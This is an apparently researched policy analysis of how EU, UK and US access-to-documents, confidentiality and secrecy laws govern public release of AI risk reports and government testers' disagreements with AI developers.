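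X submitted its first report to the Commission on 14 September 2023. Twelve days later Alexander Fanta, a journalist at Follow the Money, requested a copy. The Commission refused in November, citing X's commercial interests, and Fanta applied for a review the next day. In *X's DSA risk assessment*, Fanta (2023) compared the report to a health inspector's report on a restaurant, arguing that users need to know how a service protects them before they can judge whether it is safe.

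In December the Commission opened a formal investigation into X. It rejected Fanta's application in June 2024, more than six months after the original deadline, and cited the investigation as a second ground for refusal. It had not assessed the report individually, because it presumed that releasing any document in the investigation file would do harm. After Fanta complained to the Ombudsman, the Commission added a third ground, arguing that public reactions to the report could have interfered with the independent audit.

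The Ombudsman's staff read the report. Teresa Anjinho, who took office as Ombudsman in February 2025, rejected all three grounds for a general presumption. A report that X had to publish could not consist entirely of commercial secrets. The duty to publish applied whether or not the Commission was investigating, so lawmakers must have thought that publication would not necessarily undermine an investigation. Platforms were also free to publish their reports before the audit ended, and the Commission had announced detailed findings against X while the audit was under way.

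X published a redacted report in November 2024, on the last day allowed. Fanta complained that "key parts" were missing. A year later, Anjinho recommended that the Commission assess the unredacted report and release as much of it as possible.

The European Commission refused, arguing that releasing a report before the platform did would bypass the Digital Services Act. It also argued that if X failed to answer a consultation, officials would have to judge for themselves which passages were sensitive, but the Commission's own 2024 rules tell officials to do that when a company does not reply. The Commission also called the wish to understand a platform's risks a private interest, and said that many private interests do not add up to a public one. That is hard to reconcile with the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to publish these reports so that the public can scrutinise them.

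European Ombudsman Anjinho confirmed her finding of maladministration in her *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (7 May 2026). She wrote that platforms can enable serious violations of fundamental rights, and that the public has a growing interest in timely information about such risks, partly because AI tools are developing so fast. She said the Commission should have weighed that interest. She also doubted that disclosure would destroy companies' trust in the Commission, because the law requires them to cooperate and the Commission can fine them for refusing.

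The decision did not order the Commission to release anything. According to MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026), the Ombudsman's findings are not legally binding, and a court might view the presumption differently. In October 2026 Anjinho called for an overhaul of the 2001 access law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Ombudswoman calls for overhaul of outdated public access to documents law* (2026).

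### Would the same reasoning open an AI risk report?

Anjinho's reasoning depended heavily on X's duty to publish its report. Developers of general-purpose models have no such duty, and even those that sign the code of practice promise only summaries. A developer that sends the AI Office a full report and publishes three pages of it therefore has more reason than X to expect the rest to stay private. The Commission could also argue that Article 78 and the AI Act's rules on access to its files resemble the Digital Services Act provisions it relied on against Fanta.

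Other parts of her reasoning apply to AI with little change. She held that neither the Digital Services Act nor Regulation 1049/2001 prevails over the other, so a secrecy rule in the Act does not remove the right to request documents under the Regulation. The same should be true of the AI Act. Her point about trust also applies, because the AI Act obliges developers to supply documentation and the Commission can fine those that do not. The public's interest in knowing whether a widely used model could help criminals is at least as strong as its interest in knowing the risks of a social network.

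An applicant's chances may depend on timing. The AI Act's rules on access to the file do not apply to routine reviews, which weakens the case for a presumption against disclosure at that stage. Once the Commission opens proceedings with a view to a fine, an AI file much more closely resembles a cartel file. In Fanta's case, the Commission opened its investigation while his second application was pending and then used the investigation against him.

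An applicant who asks for a model report before any proceedings should therefore be able to insist that officials assess it individually, though the Commission would probably resist. Even with an individual assessment, the applicant may not get a useful document. In the Romanian case, Anjinho's staff inspected the papers and found sensitive operational details that the Romanian authorities had expected to stay confidential. She concluded that the Commission would have been justified in refusing access even after assessing the papers individually. With an AI report, officials could lawfully black out classifier settings, security plans and many unpublished scores. They would be most likely to release details that the developer left out of its summary but that would not help a competitor or an attacker, such as how many test runs supported a conclusion.

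Requests can also be slow. Fanta's case took about 31 months from request to decision, and in that time an AI developer may replace a model several times. An old report could still show whether the AI Office had missed a danger, but it would not help anyone decide whether to use the current model.

### Asking for the AI Office's own note

Suppose an AI Office official writes a note saying that a developer tested too few attack methods and that its "low risk" rating is unsupported. The X decision does not directly address such a note, because the Digital Services Act's publication duty applies to the platform's report and not to the Commission's internal papers. But the note might be easier to release in part than the developer's report, because it consists mainly of the official's opinion, which is not the developer's commercial information. The Commission could black out the attack methods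 and leave the conclusion.

The exception for unfinished decisions would be a bigger obstacle. If the Commission has not decided whether to act, it can argue that releasing the note would expose staff to lobbying or let the developer prepare its defence. After it decides, it can still withhold internal opinions if disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making. The courts require evidence that such a risk is real, so a general fear of outside pressure is not enough. In *Pollinis* (2025, case C-726/22 P), the Commission had refused to release governments' positions on guidance for assessing the risk of pesticides to bees. The General Court annulled the refusal, and the Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal. The ruling is encouraging for applicants who want to see how experts disagreed about a risk, but it concerned a long-running discussion of guidance, and a note about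 one company may belong to an investigation.

The note also has to exist when the applicant asks for it. Under the 2024 rules, staff do not have to register informal, preliminary exchanges of views or early versions of a document, and the system deletes unregistered emails after six months. The Commission refuses requests that would require creating a new document. If the disagreement consisted of a few messages and a remark in a meeting, there might be nothing to release. An applicant is therefore better off asking early and naming a type of document, such as "assessments of the model report for model X", than asking what the AI Office thinks.

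A request for other AI documents gives a limited idea of how a request for the assessments might go. In December 2025 a researcher asked for records of how the code of practice had been drafted, including contributions on systemic risk. He waited two months for a substantive answer, which was a proposal to cut his request to 15 documents. There were well over a thousand documents of the types he had requested. Most were participants' comments on drafts of the code, so they should have been far less sensitive than a developer's risk report.

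### The rule that opened the pesticide studies

People who ask for information about pesticides can use a stronger rule. Article 6 of the Aarhus Regulation, a 2006 law on environmental information held by EU institutions, automatically recognises an overriding public interest in disclosure if the information "relates to emissions into the environment". The institution then cannot refuse disclosure to protect a company's commercial interests.

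The General Court applied this rule in two judgments on the same day in March 2019. In *Tweedie* (case T-716/14), the applicant had asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) for two studies used to set a safe daily intake of the weedkiller glyphosate. In *Hautala* (case T-329/17), four members of the European Parliament had asked for the methods and results of unpublished studies on whether glyphosate causes cancer. EFSA had refused both requests, mainly to protect the companies that owned the studies.

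The court annulled the refusals. It reasoned that farmers release glyphosate into the environment whenever they use it as intended, so its emissions are real and foreseeable. The public has an interest in knowing what these emissions do as well as how large they are. Even laboratory studies of glyphosate's health effects therefore relate to emissions.

The AI Act contains no equivalent, and the Aarhus Regulation is unlikely to fill the gap. A report might cover whether a model could help someone make and release a dangerous virus, and the release of an organism can count as an emission. But that release would depend on a criminal choosing to use the model and succeeding, and the courts have excluded purely hypothetical emissions. Information about the electricity that models consume is closer to the rule's subject, but even complete figures would not show whether a model's safeguards work.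 The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) reports that an inquiry into energy information ended in October.

EU lawmakers could write a similar rule for AI, under which an overriding public interest in disclosure would automatically exist for information about the systemic risks of a model on the market. If the rule left the public security exception in place, as the Aarhus rule does, it would not force officials to publish instructions for attackers. But the Aarhus rule also excludes investigations, particularly those into possible breaches of EU law. If lawmakers copied that exclusion, the new rule would stop helping applicants once the AI Office's disagreement with a developer became serious enough for a formal case.

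For food safety, lawmakers went further in 2019 and required EFSA to publish the studies that companies submit with their applications, except for the confidential parts. Since March 2021, people have been able to read many of these studies without filing a request.

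## What limits the UK AI Security Institute, which depends on voluntary access?

Britain has no counterpart to Article 78. No Act of Parliament sets out what AISI must keep secret about a developer or gives AISI a right to examine models. General law imposes some confidentiality duties but leaves AISI fairly free to publish its own conclusions. Its need to stay on good terms with the companies is probably the stronger restraint, because a developer that dislikes what AISI publishes can withhold its next model.

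### A unit of the Cabinet Office

AISI spent its first years in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, divided that department's work among other ministries and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports him and his ministers, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Because AISI is part of the Cabinet Office and not a separate legal body, ministers can decide what it publishes, and the Cabinet Office is responsible for answering freedom-of-information requests about its work. AISI describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of AI's risks, which makes the public a secondary audience.

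In *Our First Year*, published in November 2024, AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, welcomed a government plan to put the institute "onto a statutory footing", which they called critical to its power and independence. Two years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the British system.

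The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In October the government said it would look at stronger protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) gives the reporting of serious incidents and near misses as an example. That measure would not give AISI a right to test models or a duty to publish its findings.

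A statute would not necessarily make AISI more open, because when Parliament gives a body power to demand companies' secrets, it often makes disclosing them a crime. For example, the Financial Conduct Authority can require banks to hand over records, but its staff commit an offence if they reveal confidential information from those records without a specific legal ground. AISI has no power to demand records, and its staff are not covered by a special offence of this kind.

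The AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on voluntary agreements for now. It has announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, but such memoranda are not usually contracts. AISI may also have signed binding non-disclosure agreements before testing particular models, but it does not appear to have published any.

AISI's dependence on voluntary access became obvious in September 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it before release. AISI could not demand the model, as a regulator could have. According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), the decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review the most advanced models. A Cabinet Office spokesperson responded mildly, saying that AISI continued to collaborate closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly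 withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should do more work that does not need early access, such as helping to set requirements for private firms that test AI. AISI would then also have less to lose by offending a developer.

### What AISI says it will publish

AISI's 2023 founding paper referred to "publicly accountable evaluations" and promised to share findings with the public "as appropriate". The policy was narrower by February 2024, when the AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, said it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It also said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. Ilott and Leung later wrote that AISI could not release all its results because they often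 contained sensitive material.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes some reports on named models, such as its evaluation of the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and others that combine results from many models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 systems and says that testers found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they examined. In one comparison of two models released six months apart, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the safeguards of one as of the other. The report's summary names neither model, and AISI says it did not intend to compare developers. A hospital choosing between two products could not tell from the summary which has the weaker safeguards.

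AISI can be blunt about the industry as a whole. In November 2026 it said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The prime minister's office published a four-page letter to him from the AI Security Institute (2026) on the same day as that article. But AISI can criticise safety methods in general without disclosing whether it accepts a particular company's risk assessment, and it does not promise in any of its policy statements to publish that.

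Developers learn the results before the public does. The AI Security Institute says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it needs enough time to report to a company before the model's release. It also drafts much of its report before testing begins, including the kinds of headline statement it expects to make, so it could prepare a public version at the same time, even on a tight schedule.

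AISI has not disclosed whether a developer also sees the version meant for publication, how long it has to comment, or whether it can block a passage. If the developer could only correct errors and point out trade secrets, AISI's conclusion would stay intact, but if its approval were required, it could suppress that conclusion.

Some of the secrecy protects AISI from the developer. AISI asks companies to guarantee that they will not log its tests, and in 2024 it was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that might involve national security. A company could therefore be told that AISI disagrees without being told all the reasons. Inside AISI, staff see sensitive material only if they need it, and they use code names for the main companies and for each test of an unreleased model. These precautions against leaks are sensible, but they also mean that few colleagues would notice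 if a manager dropped a disagreement from a report.

### What binds the people who do the reviews

A developer does not need a contract to protect its secrets, because English law recognises a separate claim for breach of confidence. In *Coco v A.N. Clark* (1969), a dispute over a moped engine, the High Court held that a claimant normally has to show three things:

- the information is confidential in nature, so it is not already public or trivial;
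- the recipient got it in circumstances that created a duty to keep it confidential;
- the recipient used or disclosed it without permission, to the claimant's detriment.

An unpublished safeguards report that a developer sends to AISI for testing would probably meet the first two conditions, even if the covering memorandum is not legally binding. But "we do not think this evidence supports a low rating" is AISI's own opinion, and if the rating is already public, publishing that opinion need not disclose anything the developer confided.

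Even when the three conditions are met, a defendant can argue that disclosure was in the public interest. The leading example, *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1985), is close to AI testing. Former employees of a company that made breath-testing machines gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the machines' accuracy. Police were using the results to prosecute drivers. The Court of Appeal allowed publication because inaccurate readings could lead to wrongful convictions, even though the company had not necessarily done anything wrong.

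AISI could use the same argument if a developer's private test results showed a serious danger in a model that millions of people were already using. It would have to explain why publication was necessary, since the courts also consider whether telling a responsible authority would have been enough. AISI can privately warn ministers, the police or the National Cyber Security Centre. The defence is therefore stronger for a danger that users must act on themselves than for a disagreement over how many tests a company should have run.

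Individual officials have less freedom to publish than the institute does. The Civil Service Code, which forms part of their terms of employment, forbids them to disclose official information without authority, even after they leave. "Official information" is broad enough to include AISI's own opinions, so a scientist needs permission to publish a dissent even if it contains no trade secrets. The code also forbids officials to mislead Parliament or the public, so a manager may tell a scientist not to reveal that AISI disagrees with a developer, but may not tell the scientist to say that it agrees.

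Outside specialists are bound by any duties in their contracts and by the ordinary duty of confidence. This matters in practice because AISI has used outside firms since its early days, including Trail of Bits for cyber-attack research and Faculty AI for work on bypassing safeguards.

The Official Secrets Act 1989 adds criminal penalties, with a maximum of two years in prison, for civil servants and government contractors who make certain disclosures without lawful authority. It does not cover all official information. Three of its categories could catch material in an AI review:

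- information about security or intelligence, if its disclosure is damaging;
- confidential information from another country's government, again if disclosure is damaging, which could include results that CAISI shared after a joint test;
- information whose disclosure leads to a crime or is likely to, such as a working method for making a model help with a cyber-attack.

An unpublished benchmark score would not normally fall into any of the categories of information protected by the Official Secrets Act 1989. The Act contains no public interest defence, as the House of Lords confirmed in *R v Shayler* (2002), a case about a former MI5 officer. But an official who publishes a report as part of their duties has lawful authority, so the Act mainly restrains people who disclose information without authorisation and does little to stop AISI from publishing.

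Whistleblowing law protects workers from dismissal or other retaliation if they report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger in the right way, but not if the disclosure is itself a crime. An official can also complain to the independent Civil Service Commission about a breach of the Civil Service Code. Neither route suits a scientist whose only complaint is that AISI should have published a more critical report. The parliamentary committee included insufficient protection for whistleblowers in the ten gaps it identified.

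### A disagreement memo under the Freedom of Information Act

People in any country can request information under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, and public bodies must normally reply within 20 working days. An applicant who is refused can ask for an internal review and then complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator. Unlike the European Ombudsman, the Commissioner can order the body to release the information. Either side can appeal to a tribunal.

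Suppose an AISI official has written a memo about a model already on sale. The developer has publicly rated the risk of cyber misuse as low. The memo quotes the company's unpublished test scores and describes AISI's own tests, including the attacks that worked. One paragraph comes from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The memo concludes that the risk is moderate and recommends a new law. The Act gives a right to information, not to whole documents, so officials must consider each part of the memo separately and release any information that no exemption covers.

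| Exemption | Part of the memo it fits best | Public interest test? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 41: information obtained in confidence | The developer's test scores | No separate test, but the defence to breach of confidence applies |
| Section 43: trade secrets and commercial interests | The test scores, and possibly AISI's conclusion | Yes |
| Section 35: making government policy | The recommendation of a new law | Yes |
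| Section 36: frank advice and the conduct of public affairs | AISI's conclusion, if section 35 does not cover it | Yes |
| Section 24: national security | The attacks that worked | Yes |
| Section 23: information from or about the security services | The GCHQ paragraph | No |

Where the public interest test applies, the department must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it is greater. Section 41 reverses this default for information whose disclosure would breach a confidence. That information stays secret unless the public interest in disclosure is strong enough to give the department a defence in court.

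Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would, or would be likely to, harm somebody's commercial interests. A developer might say that the word "moderate" would drive customers away. The department would need evidence that this risk was real and significant, and even then it would have to weigh the customers' own interest in knowing. If a government tester rates a product as riskier than its maker does, that is the kind of information the public interest test is meant to keep available to buyers.

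Section 35 covers information that relates to the formulation or development of government policy. Officials could argue that it covers a memo about one company's test results because the memo helped ministers decide whether to legislate, though such a memo is not obviously about policy. The argument usually weakens once ministers have decided, and the Act requires departments to give particular weight to releasing the facts behind a decision.

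Section 36 is more flexible. To use it, a minister must reasonably believe that disclosure would inhibit frank advice or discussion, or otherwise harm the conduct of public affairs. While a review is under way, officials could plausibly argue that scientists would write blander memos if they expected them to become public. That argument is less convincing for a finished conclusion, because AISI already publishes the conclusions of some evaluations under its own name.

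A better argument for secrecy under section 36 is that developers would otherwise stop sharing their models. In the dispute over X's risk report, the European Ombudsman doubted a similar claim because EU law obliges platforms to cooperate. The claim is stronger in Britain, where AISI's inability to compel developers to cooperate helps its legal case for keeping a disagreement secret. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 shows that a developer can refuse access, although the company's reasons were unclear and nobody has shown that an AISI publication prompted the decision.

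Section 24 applies if withholding the information is required to safeguard national security. That would be a good reason to remove working attacks but a poor one to remove the word "moderate", unless the word revealed something the government had learned from intelligence. AISI's former department has used the exemption successfully. *Decision notice* (2025), from the Information Commissioner's Office, concerns a request for information about the 2024 general election. The department released one part of the information during the investigation, and the Commissioner rejected the complaint about its use of section 24.

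A separate exemption for ongoing research could delay release if AISI plans to publish a report and early disclosure would harm the work. The department can also refuse to say whether it holds a memo if the answer itself would reveal exempt information, such as the existence of an unannounced model.

Section 78 confirms that the Act itself does not prevent AISI from publishing the memo voluntarily. However, the duty of confidence would bar it from publishing the test scores, and the Official Secrets Act would bar it from publishing parts of the rest.

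### Why section 41 protects the developer's data better than AISI's conclusions

Section 41 covers only information "obtained" from another person, a limit the Information Tribunal examined in *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006). The council, which owned an airport, refused to give a journalist details of the terms it had agreed with the airline Ryanair, partly because it considered them confidential.

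The tribunal held that the council had not obtained the agreement from Ryanair, because both sides had negotiated the terms. It accepted that section 43 applied, but found that the public interest favoured disclosure. It also refused to rely on the council's guesses about how disclosure would hurt Ryanair, which had supplied no evidence.

A developer's test scores are much easier to fit within section 41 than the airport deal, a jointly negotiated contract, because the developer created them and sent them to AISI expecting it to keep them private. AISI's conclusion did not come from the developer, so the case for keeping it outside section 41 is even stronger than it was for the contract. The exemption would still protect a sentence in AISI's memo if releasing it would reveal what the developer had said in confidence. AISI would therefore need to edit "The company's score of 14 percent is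 too high for a low rating" before release, but not "we do not accept the low rating".

AISI's own test results are harder to classify, but a developer could compare them to medical records. The Commissioner has accepted that a hospital obtains the information in a patient's records from the patient, even though doctors write most of the notes after their own examinations. By the same reasoning, AISI might obtain its results from the developer whose model it tests. The analogy is weakest for a model sold to the public, which anyone can test. For an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, the developer would have a reasonable argument, though no tribunal seems to have decided the point.

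*Derry* also matters for AISI's agreements with developers. The two sides presumably negotiated the terms on who may see a draft or veto a passage, so section 41 should not cover those terms. The tribunal accepted that a contract might contain technical information that one side had supplied in confidence, and a description of a developer's security systems could qualify. The department could still try to withhold the terms under sections 36 and 43, but an applicant who asked only for the clauses on publication would have a fairly good case.

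### What the Commissioner has decided about AI and technology companies

Two recent decisions give some idea of how these exemptions work, though neither is about reviews of advanced AI models. In December 2025 the ICO (2025) ruled on a request about ministers' meetings with Amazon concerning an £8 billion investment by its cloud business. The technology department had released some information and withheld the rest under sections 36 and 43, and the Commissioner held that it was entitled to withhold it. Both exemptions carry a public interest test, so he must have found the case for secrecy stronger than the case for release, at least for the details still in dispute.

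The second decision concerns something closer to a technical assessment. Someone had asked the Home Office for its evaluation of pilot tests of AI tools for processing asylum applications. In June 2026 the ICO (2026) accepted the department's reliance on section 35(1)(a), which covers the formulation of government policy, and on section 41(1). The section 35 finding means that an evaluation of an AI tool's performance can count as policy material, and that the public interest did not require its release. The section 41 finding means that at least some of the information came from outside the Home Office, and that disclosing it would have been a breach of confidence that somebody could sue over.

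The Home Office decision suggests that a request for an AISI memo could fail. The request in that case failed even though people affected by asylum decisions have an obvious interest in knowing how well the tools work. But the Home Office was deciding how to use AI in its own work, while AISI examines products that companies sell to others. A memo about a finished review of a public product is less closely connected to policy, and under the reasoning in *Derry*, section 41 would still not cover AISI's own conclusion.

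Nobody appears to have tested this by asking for an AISI disagreement memo. The known requests are about companies' wider dealings with government. One applicant asked for all current and former legal agreements with 14 named companies, including two Anthropic companies, and the UK government refused because finding them would exceed the Act's cost limit. A request for one agreement with one developer would be harder to refuse on that ground.

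In another request, the consultancy Valliance asked about the government's memorandum with OpenAI. The technology department replied that it had not carried out any trials under the memorandum, as UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reports. This useful answer concerned the department's own activity and contained no company secrets. A question such as "Has AISI recorded a disagreement with the published risk assessment for model X?" might likewise get a yes or no, even if any memo recording the disagreement stayed secret.

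### Parliament's access

Members of Parliament can ask AISI questions that an ordinary applicant cannot. Select committees, which examine the work of government departments, have a formal power to call for people, papers and records. They rarely try to force ministers to comply, and officials who appear before them speak on behalf of their ministers. A committee can take evidence in private and agree to omit sensitive passages from the published transcript. Parliamentary privilege also prevents a developer from suing an official over evidence given to a committee. If ministers allowed it, AISI could therefore explain a disagreement to MPs with less legal risk than if it published the same explanation on its website.

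The Business and Trade Committee has had difficulty scheduling a meeting with AISI. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September 2026 (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He complained that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and had waited almost two months for a reply. AISI had then proposed a date when Parliament would be in recess for the party conferences. Byrne called the meeting central to the committee's inquiry and asked for an answer by 15 September.

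He complained about delay. He did not say that AISI had refused to discuss its findings or had cited a duty to a developer, so the letter is not evidence that confidentiality kept anything from Parliament.

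## Which US federal laws bind officials who review AI models?

A CAISI official who reveals a company's secrets without legal authority commits a crime. The main prohibition, the Trade Secrets Act, covers employees throughout the federal government. Two narrower statutes cover information obtained through research partnerships and export controls. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), by contrast, favors release. Except where export controls are involved, these laws allow CAISI to say publicly that it disagrees with a developer, as long as it does not reveal the developer's data.

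### The Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) applies to federal officers and employees, and to company staff on loan to an agency under an official exchange scheme. It does not list ordinary contractors, so an outside testing firm's duties come mainly from its contract.

The Act covers far more than trade secrets. The text in Justia's *2015 US Code* (2015) includes anything that "concerns or relates to" a business's processes, operations or style of work, as well as its confidential statistics and finances. It applies to what companies give officials and also to what officials learn from an agency's own "examination or investigation", which, read literally, could include the results of CAISI's tests. A convicted official loses their job and faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both.

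The Trade Secrets Act punishes only disclosures that are not "authorized by law", which narrows it a great deal. The Department of Justice (2004) explains that FOIA authorizes the release of any information that its exemptions don't cover. That was the view of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which decides many of these disputes. Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, is the one that usually matters for company information. If no exemption covers a sentence in a CAISI report, publishing that sentence is not a crime under the Act.

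If Exemption 4 does cover the sentence, CAISI normally needs some other legal authority to publish it. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit held that the Trade Secrets Act prohibits disclosure of at least everything within Exemption 4. The Supreme Court has since widened the exemption, and according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4*, a guide for federal agencies, some information may now be exempt from FOIA without being covered by that criminal law. An official who published such information could still risk prosecution.

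In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency's regulation authorizes disclosure only if Congress gave the agency power to make such a rule and the agency followed the proper procedure. A publication policy on CAISI's website would not be enough to authorize disclosure.

An official who publishes a report with their superiors' approval is unlikely to be prosecuted. In *United States v. Wallington* (1989), an appeals court upheld a customs official's conviction for passing on information from background checks. But it read the Trade Secrets Act as punishing only people who know that the information is confidential, meaning that official policy, a regulation or a law forbids its disclosure.

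An employee who goes to the press without approval has less protection. Federal whistleblowing law protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, but not public disclosures that a statute specifically prohibits. The employee can safely take the same information to the agency's inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles whistleblowers' reports.

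### What CAISI has agreed with developers

CAISI's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, were memoranda of understanding, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. MeriTalk reports that they gave the centre access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research. NIST calls the newer arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI simply "agreements".

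None of these announcements covers who may publish test results, whether a developer sees a draft, or whether it can block a passage. The one clue about practice is from September 2025, when NIST referred readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's own blog posts for the security improvements that followed from CAISI's tests. Nothing shows that the agreements required this.

The type of agreement matters because CAISI also uses a more formal one. It signed a cooperative research and development agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for secure computing, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. Congress attached two secrecy rules to such agreements in 15 U.S.C. § 3710a(c)(7), which Midpage summarises in its account of *Hitkansut v. United States* (2013), a case about access to research records:

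- The agency must not disclose confidential business information that it obtained from its partner.
- The agency may protect information that the joint research produced for up to five years, if that information would have been confidential had it come from the partner.

The second rule could let CAISI withhold its own test results, which FOIA might otherwise make public. But CAISI doesn't have to use the rule, so it could still publish the results unless it had promised not to.

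It is uncertain whether the rules apply to the developers' memoranda. PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §3710a* describes a cooperative research agreement as a partnership in which a federal laboratory and outsiders share resources to do research. A developer could argue that its memorandum fits that description, whatever the document is called.

Anyone could request the memoranda themselves under FOIA. In a 2016 case about immigration detention contracts, a federal court held that Exemption 4 did not cover negotiated terms, reasoning much as the British tribunal did in *Derry*. The exemption should therefore not cover a clause about who approves CAISI's publications. But getting the documents may take a lawsuit. The Intercept (2026) had to sue for the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and many of the more than 400 pages it received were heavily redacted.

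### Export controls allow more secrecy

The strictest of the three statutes, 50 U.S.C. § 4820(h), applies when the Commerce Department uses its powers over exports. The department must withhold information connected with export licences, investigations and other export-control work unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest.

This rule covers the government's own conclusions as well as the company's papers. It expressly includes licensing decisions and the department's replies when companies ask how the controls apply to a product. If officials refused a licence because they thought a model more dangerous than its developer did, the refusal and the reasons would be secret. A court record on Justia shows that, under an earlier version of the law, the department would not reveal even the names of licence holders.

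The rule should not apply to CAISI's voluntary tests, because they are not export-control work. It would probably apply to a test report that CAISI wrote for a licensing decision. The U.S. Code also lets the department share licensing information with other agencies case by case, so CAISI staff could learn things about a developer that they are not allowed to publish.

The department must give the information to a relevant congressional committee if the committee's chair or ranking minority member asks for it. The committee may publish confidential submissions only if the full committee decides that keeping them secret would be contrary to the national interest.

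### What counts as confidential business information

FOIA applies only to federal agencies, and the states have their own public-records laws. Exemption 4, one of FOIA's nine exemptions, protects trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that is "obtained from a person" and is privileged or confidential.

The D.C. Circuit defines a trade secret more narrowly for FOIA than other laws do. The secret must relate directly to how a company makes its product. In a 2001 case, the court held that an airbag's features and performance did not qualify. By analogy, a developer's training method could be a trade secret, but the fact that its model helps with cyber-attacks would not be. That fact could still count as confidential commercial information, so most disputes are about what "confidential" means.

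For 45 years, the leading test came from *National Parks v. Morton* (1974). Information was confidential if releasing it would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would substantially harm the company's competitive position. In *Critical Mass* (1992), the D.C. Circuit limited this test to information that companies had to supply. Information they supplied voluntarily was confidential if they did not normally make it public.

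The Supreme Court rejected the *National Parks* test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each shop in the country received in food-stamp payments. A trial judge found the claims of competitive harm speculative and ordered the data released, but the Supreme Court ruled for the retailers. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

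The ruling changed less for CAISI than for most regulators, because *Critical Mass* already protected voluntary submissions generously. A developer's unpublished test scores would normally be confidential under either approach.

The second condition gives CAISI some control over what it may publish later. The Supreme Court did not decide whether an assurance of privacy is always necessary, and lower courts have differed. But if an agency announces that it will publish certain information, a company that then hands it over generally cannot call it confidential, according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*. CAISI could therefore write into its agreements that it will publish, for example, the number of test runs behind a developer's conclusion, though the developer would be free to refuse.

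An AI developer also has to show more than a risk of embarrassment or bad publicity. In 2013 a federal court in Washington held that harm to a company's reputation does not make information "commercial". In 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that the commercial consequences of disclosure are not enough either, because the information must be commercial in itself.

### Hearing aids, raisins and the Boeing 737 MAX

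CAISI's own opinions and test results are harder to withhold under Exemption 4 because government staff produce them rather than "obtain" them from a company. In *Consumers Union v. Veterans Administration* (1969), the closest precedent for AI testing, government staff had tested hearing aids with government equipment. The court held that the exemption did not cover the test data because only the hearing aids had come from outside the government.

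Later courts have been more protective of companies. In *Lion Raisins v. Department of Agriculture* (2004), a federal appeals court in California accepted that inspectors' observations of raisins, including their colour, size and sugar content, were information obtained from the producer. This ruling is hard to reconcile with the hearing-aid case. The raisin ruling comes from a higher court, but it does not bind courts in Washington, where requesters often sue federal agencies.

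CAISI's lawyers would worry most about the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Flyers Rights v. FAA* (2023). After two fatal crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration reviewed Boeing's changes to the 737 MAX, and a passengers' group asked for the documents. The agency withheld Boeing's papers and some of its own comments. The courts allowed it to withhold the comments because they contained information from Boeing or would have let a reader work it out.

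An agency's analysis does not become secret just because it discusses a company's documents. In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. HHS* (1999), a court held that Exemption 4 did not cover a government audit that went beyond summarising what an outsider had supplied. Together, the cases suggest a test of whether a reader could work out the developer's private data from CAISI's sentence. "The safety margin is too small" usually passes this test, but "The safety margin of 3 points is too small" fails if the developer has kept the figure private.

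A company's name alone can sometimes reveal sensitive information. In 2015 a court let the Department of Homeland Security withhold the names of companies in a pilot security programme, even where they appeared only in emails between officials. A developer could rely on that case to keep its submission of an unannounced model secret.

### Unfinished criticism and final positions

Exemption 5 protects internal and interagency documents that the government could also withhold in a lawsuit. Its most important part covers deliberations before a decision. The courts want officials to be free to criticise a proposal, or change their minds, without having to defend every draft in public. They also want to keep people from mistaking a rejected argument for the reason behind the agency's decision.

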